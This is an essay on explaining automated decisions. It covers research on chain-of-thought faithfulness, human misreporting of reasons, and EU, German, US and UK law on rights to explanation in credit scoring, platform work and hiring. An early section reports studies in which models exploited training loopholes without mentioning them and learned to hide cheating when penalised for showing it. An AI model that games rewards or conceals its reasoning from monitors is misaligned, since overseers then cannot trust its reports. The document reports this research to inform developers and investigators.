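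Models are less reliable at identifying what would have changed their decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and then to alter each person's details so that the prediction would reverse. The alterations worked 97 percent of the time but were usually far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36 percent of the alterations reversed the prediction. The newest models may do better, but a lender can instead find the change with a search like the one in the last section, and run the altered application to confirm that the decision changes.

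### How training can make reasoning less informative

Developers often reward a model for a correct answer or a finished task, whatever its chain of thought contains. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) finds that such training can raise a model's reward while its chain of thought still leaves out the shortcuts it takes. The omissions were more extreme in Anthropic's 2025 experiments, where models that learned in training to exploit loopholes in a task usually mentioned them in less than 2 percent of cases.

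Penalising a model whenever its chain of thought shows it cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Suppose cheating on a programming task earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 4, and the developer subtracts 8 points if the chain of thought mentions cheating. Open cheating now earns 2 points, less than honest work, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 10. If the model ever happens to cheat silently, training will make that more common. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which strong pressure of this kind led models to hide what they were doing. A developer who wants to use the chain of thought as evidence should therefore avoid training on it directly, or at least tell investigators about any such training.

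Developers also train models to write less, because every word costs money. Shorter reasoning might leave out more of the real reasons. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three ways of shortening it on three small models. By Mayne and colleagues' measure, the explanations became less useful in 11 of 15 settings. But most models still acknowledged outside influences about as often as before, except when training had shortened the reasoning drastically.

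Most of the loss came from decisions becoming less consistent. Before the training, one model diagnosed diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and in almost nobody else, and glucose appeared in its reasoning as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, it also diagnosed diabetes in about a quarter of its answers about patients with normal glucose. Its explanation hardly changed, with glucose still presented as the main risk factor.

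The problem affects leading models too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors'. Training pressure might be the cause, but a more capable model may also need to write out less of its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. It also cites research in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. If so, an agent's plan for a difficult job may be better evidence of its real reasons than its reasoning about an easy question.

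### People misreport their reasons too

In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Ernest Davis compares a system trained on pictures of cats to a person with a gut instinct for cats. The person may afterwards mention pointy ears and a tail, but that doesn't explain how they recognised the animal. Psychologists have tested such explanations much as researchers now test language models.

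In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. The position was much like a planted hint, but the researchers couldn't say which shoppers it had swayed, because some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. With a language model, they could have moved the stockings and asked again, and the model would have had no memory of its first choice.

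In the first choice-blindness experiment, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and co-authors showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at once in about 13 percent of these rounds. In many of the others, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

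The stakes in both experiments were trivial, and people may know their reasons better when they refuse someone a loan. But the photograph experiment shows that a fluent explanation proves little about someone's real reasons, since people could give one for the opposite of the choice they had made. A loan officer who explains a refusal from memory might also give reasons that weren't the real ones.

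### Letting someone else check

An explanation has to predict something before anyone other than its author can check it. "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" makes no prediction, but an examiner can test "With one missed payment fewer, you would have scored 325" if the lender has kept the application and the same version of the model.

Such tests can be cheap even when nobody knows the cause in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent investigates another model's unexpected behaviour by editing the prompt and running it again. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The agent tested whether two misleading names in the code, "max" and "min", were causing the error. When it changed them to "a" and "b",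 the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal patterns, and none helped an AI agent predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. They used the tools only to read the patterns, so the result doesn't count against experiments that alter them, such as Anthropic's. But it suggests that an examiner checking whether a reason is real should start by changing it and running the model again.

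The examiner, not the company, should choose the changes and base them on real applicants' records, because a disguise like the one Slack and colleagues built depends on recognising unrealistic data. She also has to know that she is testing the model that made the decision. The company could give an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of each version before using it, so that it couldn't later substitute a better-behaved one. She should also rerun some past decisions, in case other software overrides the model for real customers.

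To check a language model's explanation, an examiner also needs the model's full chain of thought and enough repeated runs to distinguish a real effect from chance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show outsiders only a summary of their newest models' reasoning, and a summary can omit an influence that the full text mentions.

An applicant can do almost none of this alone, because he sees only one decision and can't query the model. A regulator or ombudsman could run the tests for him. Bordt and colleagues also mention that people could pool the decisions and explanations they receive. If a lender tells 500 people that their income was too low, and a consumer group finds that the lender had accepted many others with lower incomes and otherwise similar records, the lender will have to give a better reason.

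## What explanations the law lets people demand

An applicant who can't check a lender's reasons depends on the law to make the lender give them, and to give someone else the power to check them. In the EU, most of that law is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed companies' use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

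Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask a company whether it makes such decisions about them and, if it does, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears in neither article, only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble. Courts use the recital to interpret the articles, but it imposes no duties of its own.

Scholars were arguing about this before the regulation applied. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They pointed out that legislators had considered putting the right in an article but left it in the preamble, and that Articles 13 and 14, on what a company must tell people when it obtains their data, contain the same phrase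 about meaningful information. The company hasn't decided anything at that stage, so they thought the phrase could only mean a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if people can use it, and that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

Under the narrow reading, the lender could limit its letter to saying that it uses income, missed payments and time at an address to predict repayment. Under the wide reading, it would have to tell the applicant that his two missed payments lowered his score by 80 points.

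### When a score counts as a decision

Banks often turn down loans based on a score that a credit bureau such as SCHUFA calculated. The bank can't explain the score because it doesn't know the formula. The bureau knows the formula, but it could say that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. This left applicants with a right to information that neither company would provide.

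The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. According to the law firm Heuking's summary (2026), a bureau that automatically generates a probability can itself be making an automated decision if the number is decisive for what a third party then does, such as granting a loan. The bureau then has to answer requests under Article 15(1)(h). But if a bank treats the score as one consideration among ten, the bureau has probably not made such a decision, and an applicant can't see from outside how the bank uses the score.

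### A contract for ten euros a month

*SCHUFA* settled who might owe an explanation but not what it should contain. The EU Court of Justice answered that second question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

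CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that she couldn't work out from this how her score had come about. The judgment became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so because it thought the bureau had done enough. The bureau had told CK nothing new since losing, so she had to sue the city.

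The Vienna court that heard this second case noticed that the score the bureau had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, yet the phone company had refused her, saying she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. Either the bureau had used a different score for the phone company, or its account of the score was wrong.

The court appointed an expert to say what the bureau should disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

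- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the bureau gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for instance if everyone between 30 and 39 counts alike

The expert also wanted the bureau to provide a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. Such a list is useful because one person's score is consistent with many formulas. The loan applicant's 285 points could come from the lender's published formula, 300 + 60 − 80 + 5, or from one that subtracts only 20 points for each missed payment and another 40 for his postcode, 300 + 60 − 40 + 5 − 40. He couldn't tell the two apart from his own file, but he could with a few hundred other people's data and scores, because the wrong formula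 would soon give somebody the wrong total.

### What the Court required

The EU Court of Justice largely agreed with Selbst and Powles. It reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them, and that Article 15(1)(h) exists mainly to help people use that right. It therefore found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. Recital 71 supported this reading, though it could not have created the right alone.

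The explanation has to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied". A bureau can't satisfy this by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since neither would be concise and intelligible. It also can't refuse on the grounds that the calculation is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This would be a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed after arguing that the GDPR contained no right to explanation.

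The words "actually applied" in the judgment make faithfulness a legal requirement. Sending a letter that gives plausible but invented reasons breaks the law, however clear the letter is. On the odd score, the Court held that the bureau must explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it had disclosed.

The suggestion about counterfactuals is riskier. A lender could report whichever change suits it, truthfully saying "£7,500 more income would have been enough" without mentioning a postcode penalty. The judgment offers some protection because it also requires that the person be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's press release, adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but it is hard to see how anyone could describe the principles of a scoring formula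 without explaining that. A cautious lender would list every input it used and then give the counterfactual.

The Court did not give CK other people's scores. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or third parties' data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

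This division of labour seems sensible. An authority with the bureau's formula and a few hundred scores could run the expert's check without showing CK anyone's finances, and a company can no longer decide for itself that its secrets come first. But somebody still has to take the matter to the authority, and most people would have found another phone company rather than fight over a contract worth €120 a year. CK had already won once in 2019, and in 2025 the case went back to Vienna for the local court to apply the ruling.

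### When a score has to have done some harm

German courts continued to disagree after the ruling. In April 2025 a regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), held that a bureau must explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrets were no obstacle. Nine months later, an appeal court took a much stricter view of when Article 22 applies. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) limits it to automated decisions that take legal effect directly, without a third party stepping in on its own responsibility, so creating a score or passing it on isn't enough.

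On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on claims against SCHUFA by four people who had asked it in 2023 how it calculated their scores. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), they received a table of scores, rating grades and probabilities, and a reference to further information online. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the most important criteria. The Federal Court set that order aside because the Dresden court had not established whether the scores had determined any decision. It held that, under Article 15(1)(h), a claimant must show that a company's decision about a contract depended substantially on the score and seriously affected the claimant.

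Proving that the score was decisive could have been impossible for claimants, because the bank holds the evidence. The Federal Court therefore lightened the burden. *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that a claimant needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. SCHUFA can try to rebut this, for instance by showing that the bank refused because of the applicant's income. It would need the bank's help, but it can get that help much more easily than the applicant can, because the bank is its customer. If the rebuttal succeeds, the applicant still learns that the score wasn't the problem.

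SCHUFA does not have to comply with the Dresden order, at least for now. But the Federal Court also found that the 2023 letters would have been inadequate if the claimants turn out to have the right, and Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the court thought SCHUFA had failed to show transparently how it calculated the scores. The four cases are back in Dresden, where the claimants can try to show that they lost a contract because of a score.

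The requirement of an actual disadvantage is the weak part of this. *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Transparenz beim Schufa-Score* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the claimants' lawyer, Axel Rinkler, argued at the hearing in June that explanations should be preventive, so that people could deal with errors before a bank refused them. Under the Federal Court's reading, somebody planning to buy a flat has to be turned down before they can demand an explanation. Anyone can still ask a bureau for the data it holds on them without having been refused, and that is enough to discover somebody else's missed payment on their record. It won't show them that an accurate and apparently harmless fact is lowering their score by 80 points.

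Article 15(1)(h) arguably left room for a more generous answer, because it requires meaningful information "at least in those cases" where Article 22 applies, which suggests there might be others. But *Dun & Bradstreet* was about a person who had been refused, and most of the EU Court's reasoning depends on the right to contest a decision. That reasoning is much weaker where nobody has made a decision yet.

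### Germany's scoring rule

A German statute has since removed most of the problem for scores. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act came into force on 20 November 2026. Its text is in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). Anyone who calculates a score about a person's future behaviour, to help decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with them, must disclose on request:

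- the personal data and criteria used
- the weights, relative to each other, of the criteria and groups of criteria that influence the score most
- how informative the particular score is
- the scores calculated and who received them

This wording does not require the person to have been turned down, and Reuters reads it the same way. The bureau must answer within the GDPR's usual period of one month, or up to three if the request is complicated. It must keep the necessary information for a year, so a person who asks 14 months after a refusal may be too late.

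The parliamentary committee that drafted the section gave its reasons in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). To show how informative a score is, it suggests that bureaus could give a Gini coefficient. In credit scoring this is usually

Gini = 2p − 1,

where p is the proportion of pairs of borrowers, one who repaid and one who defaulted, that the score ranks correctly. A score that gets 80 percent of pairs right has a Gini coefficient of 0.6, and one that guesses has a coefficient of zero. This would finally give the public the figure missing from SCHUFA's explanations of its new score. It doesn't quite fit the statute, though, which asks about the particular score, while the coefficient describes the whole scoring system. Few borrowers will know what 0.6 means, either. "When we compare somebody who repaid with somebody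 who didn't, we get it right eight times out of ten" would be better. The committee also wants bureaus to compare the person's score with those of other parts of the population, which most people will find easier to use.

Section 37a also forbids some inputs altogether, including age, sex, names, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, and address data. An explanation showing that the bureau used one of these can prove that it broke the law. The committee said the old rule, which allowed addresses as long as they weren't the only input, took too little account of the risk of discrimination. SCHUFA's new score gives people up to 94 points for the time they have lived at their address. Somebody will probably go to court over whether that counts as address data.

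Finally, the section lets people contest a decision based on a score, state their view and have a human decide. The committee expected this to be cheap. It assumed that bureaus would receive eight million requests a year, that 5 percent of these would reveal something negative, and that 5 percent of the people affected would object. That makes 20,000 objections. At 15 minutes each and €34 an hour, they would cost the whole industry €170,000 a year. The estimate is rough, but 15 minutes to fetch the file and write a reply leaves little time to reconsider the decision.

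A refused applicant also has rights against the lender. The German act implements the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since the same day. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment from a person, including the logic and risks of the processing, and can ask the lender to review its decision. These rights apply even if the computer didn't decide alone, which avoids most of the argument about Article 22. The directive doesn't cover mortgages.

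### Uber's deactivated drivers

A month is a long time for a driver to wait to learn why Uber blocked their account. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions to block drivers' accounts. The case began in 2020, when a human rights group complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the decisions that the Dutch authority counted as automated: temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had been involved in any of them.

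Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the authority also faulted Uber for not adequately informing the drivers. Uber had temporarily suspended some of them because its software flagged them as having taken unnecessary detours to inflate fares. An explanation would have been very useful to them, because a driver suspected of fraud cannot answer the suspicion without knowing which trip prompted it. If he knew, he could reply, for example, that the road was closed.

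Uber says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also says the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two grounds in a case spanning 2018 to 2022, so it doesn't show how many people the decisions affected. The authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover, not by the number of drivers. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2 percent of worldwide turnover for 2025 and reports that Uber has appealed.

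If the facts are as the authority found them, this was an easy case because no human was involved. It is harder when an employee confirms what the software proposes. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on earlier claims by several Uber drivers and treated their deactivations as automated decisions, because it thought the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A company can't escape Article 22 just by having an employee approve each decision, but to prove that the employee's role was symbolic, a driver has to find out what the employee did.

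The EU's Platform Work Directive avoids that difficulty for people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also ask for an explanation of other decisions that an automated system took or supported. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

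### Proposals to narrow the right

Under the current Article 22, a company can argue that automation is necessary for a contract, but an applicant can reply that a human could have made the same decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article so that companies could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. People would still have the right to contest the decision. If legislators agree, companies can lawfully automate more decisions, so more people will need to rely on the explanation.

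The same proposal would let companies refuse requests for data from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. This could be a serious restriction. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a copy of her dental records even if she wanted them for a claim against her dentist. A rejected loan applicant who wants to sue for discrimination is in much the same position.

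The EU Court has already allowed refusals in a narrower class of cases. *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24) concerned a man who signed up for a German optician's newsletter, asked for his data 13 days later, and demanded at least €1,000 when the optician refused. The optician said that he did this to companies systematically. The Court accepted that even a first request can be abusive if the company proves that the person made it to manufacture a claim for compensation and not to find out about the use of their data. The ruling therefore shouldn't affect somebody who wants to know why a bank turned him down. It also shouldn't stop 500 borrowers from requesting their explanations together so that a consumer group can compare them, since the right is meant to let people check whether a lender uses their data lawfully, though a lender might still argue that such requests are abusive.

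### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains an explicit right to explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text. The right has several conditions, most of them easier to meet than the GDPR's.

The right covers decisions that the deployer, the organisation using the system, makes based on the system's output. The system needn't have decided alone. Herbert, the personnel manager, followed a hiring system's recommendation, and his decision would be covered even if he had thought about it carefully. His employer could have argued that Article 22 didn't apply because a human made the decision.

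Article 86 applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for hiring, managing workers and scoring consumers' credit. It excludes one group on the list, systems for critical infrastructure such as roads and electricity.

The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as significantly, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the condition depends on what the person considers harmful, April, whom Herbert rejected, would not first have to prove that the system discriminated against her.

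*Clear and meaningful explanations* must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. An employer might write, "The software ranked you 43rd of 200 applicants, mostly because you have no experience in sales. We read the first 30 applications." The GDPR might also require the first sentence, but the second is new, and it may matter more because the applicant learns from it that no person considered her application.

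The article sets no deadline. It also puts the duty to explain on the employer, who may have bought the software and not know why it gave someone a particular rank. An employer would be wise to have the supplier promise such explanations before signing the contract.

Under two further paragraphs, the right is subject to exceptions in EU or national law and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Borrowers and platform workers will therefore mostly use the rules described above, and Article 86 will probably matter most to people whose job applications a computer has ranked. It doesn't help the pedestrian with the broken wrist, because delivery robots aren't on the Annex III list. It's also doubtful that braking too late counts as a decision about her under the GDPR. Her realistic route to the robot's records is still a claim for compensation.

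It isn't clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation that came into force a few days earlier postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally its date didn't change. A rejected job applicant can argue that she has the right today, because the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which includes hiring systems. The employer can reply that a listed system is high-risk only because Article 6 makes it so, and Article 6 is in the postponed Section 1. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, so without it nobody can be certain which listed systems are high-risk. On the employer's reading, the right begins in practice on 2 December 2027.

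The employer's reading is probably the better one, since Article 86 applies only to systems that are both listed and high-risk, and only Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. But the legislators postponed those sections by name and could easily have postponed Article 86 too. An employer that can explain a rejection has little reason to rely on this argument.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

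Americans who are refused credit have had a right to the reasons for about fifty years, whether or not a computer was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that he can ask for them. The lender can't simply say that he failed to reach the qualifying score. If the lender used a credit report, a second statute requires it to name the bureau and disclose the credit score it used, along with the main factors that lowered that score. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

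The official commentary on Regulation B addresses the choice of comparison, which the GDPR rulings leave open. To find the principal reasons, the lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of those who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The reasons must be factors that the scoring system actually used, and the lender may not leave out a principal one, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

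These two methods can give different principal reasons. Compared with the average applicant, the man with 285 points lost most through his missed payments. Suppose that people who just pass have an average income of £45,000, 2.3 missed payments and one year at their address, which gives them 303 points. Compared with them, he loses 30 points on income and gains 12 on missed payments, so his principal reason is his income. A lender can comply using either method, but one that has to settle on a method has less freedom than one that can choose a convenient counterfactual for each applicant.

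An American notice gives the applicant less information than a good European explanation would. The lender needn't tell him how many points he lost for each reason or how close he came to approval, and he has no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. The notice's great advantage is that the lender must send it promptly to every refused applicant, without a dispute about whether the score was decisive. CK would have had her reasons within weeks if she had been applying for an American loan.

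The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced new rules on automated decisions, in force since February 2026. Mills & Reeve describe them as more permissive than the EU's, because a company can now automate significant decisions on the basis of its own legitimate interests. It must still provide information about the decisions and a way to contest them, including human review. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. Mills & Reeve doubt that the change would have made Uber's process legal.

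"Information about the decisions" is about as vague as the phrase that scholars argued over in 2017. UK courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet*, but it doesn't bind them, so a British lender could argue for the narrow reading again and describe its system only in general terms.

The table gives the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What | When |
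|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, including a bureau whose score is decisive | The person it seriously affects | The data used, and the procedure and principles actually applied | On request, normally within a month |
| German scoring rule, section 37a | Whoever calculates the score | Anyone with a score, refused or not | Data, criteria, main weights, how informative the score is, and who received it | On request, normally within a month, with records kept for a year |
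| EU Consumer Credit Directive | The lender | A consumer whose creditworthiness it assessed with automated processing | The assessment, and the logic and risks of the processing | On request, since 20 November 2026 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | The platform | A worker whose account it restricts, suspends or closes | Written reasons | By the day the decision takes effect, under national laws due by 2 December 2026 |
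| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A person seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No deadline; applies from August 2026 or December 2027, depending on the reading |
| US Regulation B | The lender | Every refused credit applicant | The specific principal reasons | Within 30 days of a complete application, or on request after the notice |
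| UK rules on automated decisions | The company that makes the decision | The person it significantly affects | Information about the decision | Since February 2026 |

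## How much explanation people should be able to obtain

The laws on explanation mostly set out who must explain a decision and when, and are much vaguer about how much the explanation must include. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for the Austrian government (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), points out that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't set out what specific information companies must give. The project behind the report produced two manuals to fill the gap, one for consumers and one for companies. Anyone writing such a manual has to decide what people need explanations for.

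### The argument from self-advocacy

The usual moral argument runs as follows:

1. People must be able to contest the decisions of powerful institutions, correct their errors, and plan their lives around their rules.
2. They can't do this without knowing the reasons for the decisions.
3. Institutions can give reasons at a tolerable cost.
4. So institutions that make such decisions owe people reasons.

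The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the fullest version in *The Right to Explanation*. She calls the abilities in the first premise "informed self-advocacy", and includes having a say in the rules. Her example of someone without these abilities is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who can't answer the charge against him or avoid breaking a law he doesn't know. She limits the right to institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. A welfare office qualifies, and so may a lender where people need credit to get on in life.

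People need different explanations to plan than to contest a decision. To plan, the loan applicant needs to know what people generally have to do to get a loan. To contest a refusal, he needs to know the rule and the lender's main reasons for thinking it a good one, so Vredenburgh's right to explanation includes some justification of the rule.

The second premise is open to doubt because people sometimes contest decisions without being given an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs in the United States for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test, and that was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people who learned their score but had no lawyer in the family would have done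 nothing, because they wouldn't have seen what was wrong with using the test.

That is probably true, but it suggests that Behm's advantage was his father's expertise, which a letter from the employer wouldn't have supplied. Vredenburgh's right to explanation therefore also includes free help from experts. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate". Before that, they could have phoned a caseworker, who would have told them which signature was missing.

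A short, general explanation is easy to provide but may be useless, and a useful one often has to be detailed and personal, which takes more work. Vredenburgh thinks institutions can usually give the general rule and leave experts to apply it. Her example is an Australian program that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A fruit picker who earned all her income in three months and rightly claimed benefits for the other nine would seem to have been earning all year. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a personal explanation. This works when the rule is at fault. If the mistake is in the data, such as another person's missed payments in an applicant's file, the applicant has to see the file.

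In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, the philosophers Kim and Routledge instead base this right on trust. They argue that consent to the use of one's data isn't a one-time transaction, particularly when a company later uses the data for something else.

### Secrets and gaming

Companies object that explanations give away trade secrets and help people cheat. The law can already deal with secrets by letting an authority or court see what the applicant can't. Cheating is harder to deal with, and how much it matters depends on what the system measures.

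In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) imagines a credit model that has learned that well-dressed people tend to repay. If the lender disclosed this, applicants would dress up to get loans. But nice clothes don't make anybody creditworthy, and Kroll thinks the lender should reject such a model anyway. If the lender instead discloses that it counts missed payments, people will try to pay on time, which is what the lender wants. So a lender that fears disclosure may have chosen poor criteria.

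Giving every reason for a decision doesn't work for systems that have to stop an opponent. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how language models explain refusals, warns that listing every reason for refusing somebody access to a computer system can help an attacker probe its defences. For welfare benefits, it favours fuller explanations, because someone who hears only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, reapply and fail again, losing months of benefits.

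A bank can partly explain its fraud checks. It shouldn't publish the exact amount at which it freezes a payment, but it can tell a customer which payment looked suspicious, because an honest customer needs to know that to clear up the problem.

Huang and Grote (2026) add in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that privileged people are better placed to exploit what they learn about a model, so disclosure could increase inequality. But secrecy may also increase it, since people with money can hire advisers who know how lenders make decisions.

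### Explaining the system instead of the decision

Kroll would rather companies disclose the assumptions and choices behind a system, and their reasons for thinking it fit for its purpose, than explain each thing it does. When a company says nobody can understand its system, he replies that the company must have had some reason to think the system adequate, and that deploying it without one is malpractice.

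Regulators are right to demand that a system be fit for its purpose, but this is not enough for an applicant, because such a system can still wrongly refuse them.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the harm a decision could do, not on who or what makes it. A loan refusal needs an explanation and many low-risk uses of AI don't, so requiring all AI to be explicable would rule out useful systems without any benefit. That seems right. More surprisingly, his "catch" is that machine learning should not make any decision that needs an explanation. He argues that an explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable, and if they know that, they can write the rules by hand and don't need machine learning.

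Knowing which considerations are acceptable is different from knowing how much each should count. A lender may be sure that income and missed payments are fair to use and that religion isn't, but not know whether a missed payment should lower a score by 40 points or 15. It can learn the weights from past loans and still publish the resulting table of points. People can also recognise a bad reason once a model uses it, even if they would never have thought to rule it out beforehand, such as scoring people by their clothes.

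### Who does the work, and for whom

Suppose hiring software invites 50 of 100 men to interview and 35 of 100 equally qualified women. Each rejected woman might receive a truthful letter saying that she lacks sales experience, but she could not tell from it that women are invited less often. Kroll objects that an individual right to explanation does not address this kind of unfairness. Comparing the two invitation rates reveals it, because the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, and American regulators treat anything below about 80 percent as evidence of discrimination.

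An individual right to an explanation also leaves the work of obtaining one to the person harmed. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) observes that requests for one's own data already take so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. It predicts that even fewer people will ask for explanations, and that the answers will often come too late to help. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

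Vredenburgh replies that free experts would see many people's cases and could notice patterns that no single applicant can. American discrimination law also requires an employer to justify its hiring practice once the statistics look suspicious, without anyone having to prove a motive. Both are good answers, but they imply that somebody other than the applicant has to find group unfairness. Huang and Grote describe the reverse case, in which a model can treat two groups equally well on average and still reject one particular person because of his race. The individual right is still necessary for cases like this.

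### Accuracy and reasons

The philosopher Elanor Taylor argues that the explanations people want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

The loan case shows a difficulty with this. A lender finds out whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. It therefore can't measure outcomes for the people with the most reason to complain.

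Good average results also don't show that a system is right about a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that gives him too much iron. If the model is 95 percent accurate, he has good grounds for thinking that he is among the 5 percent it gets wrong, but only once somebody tells him that his diet produced the rating.

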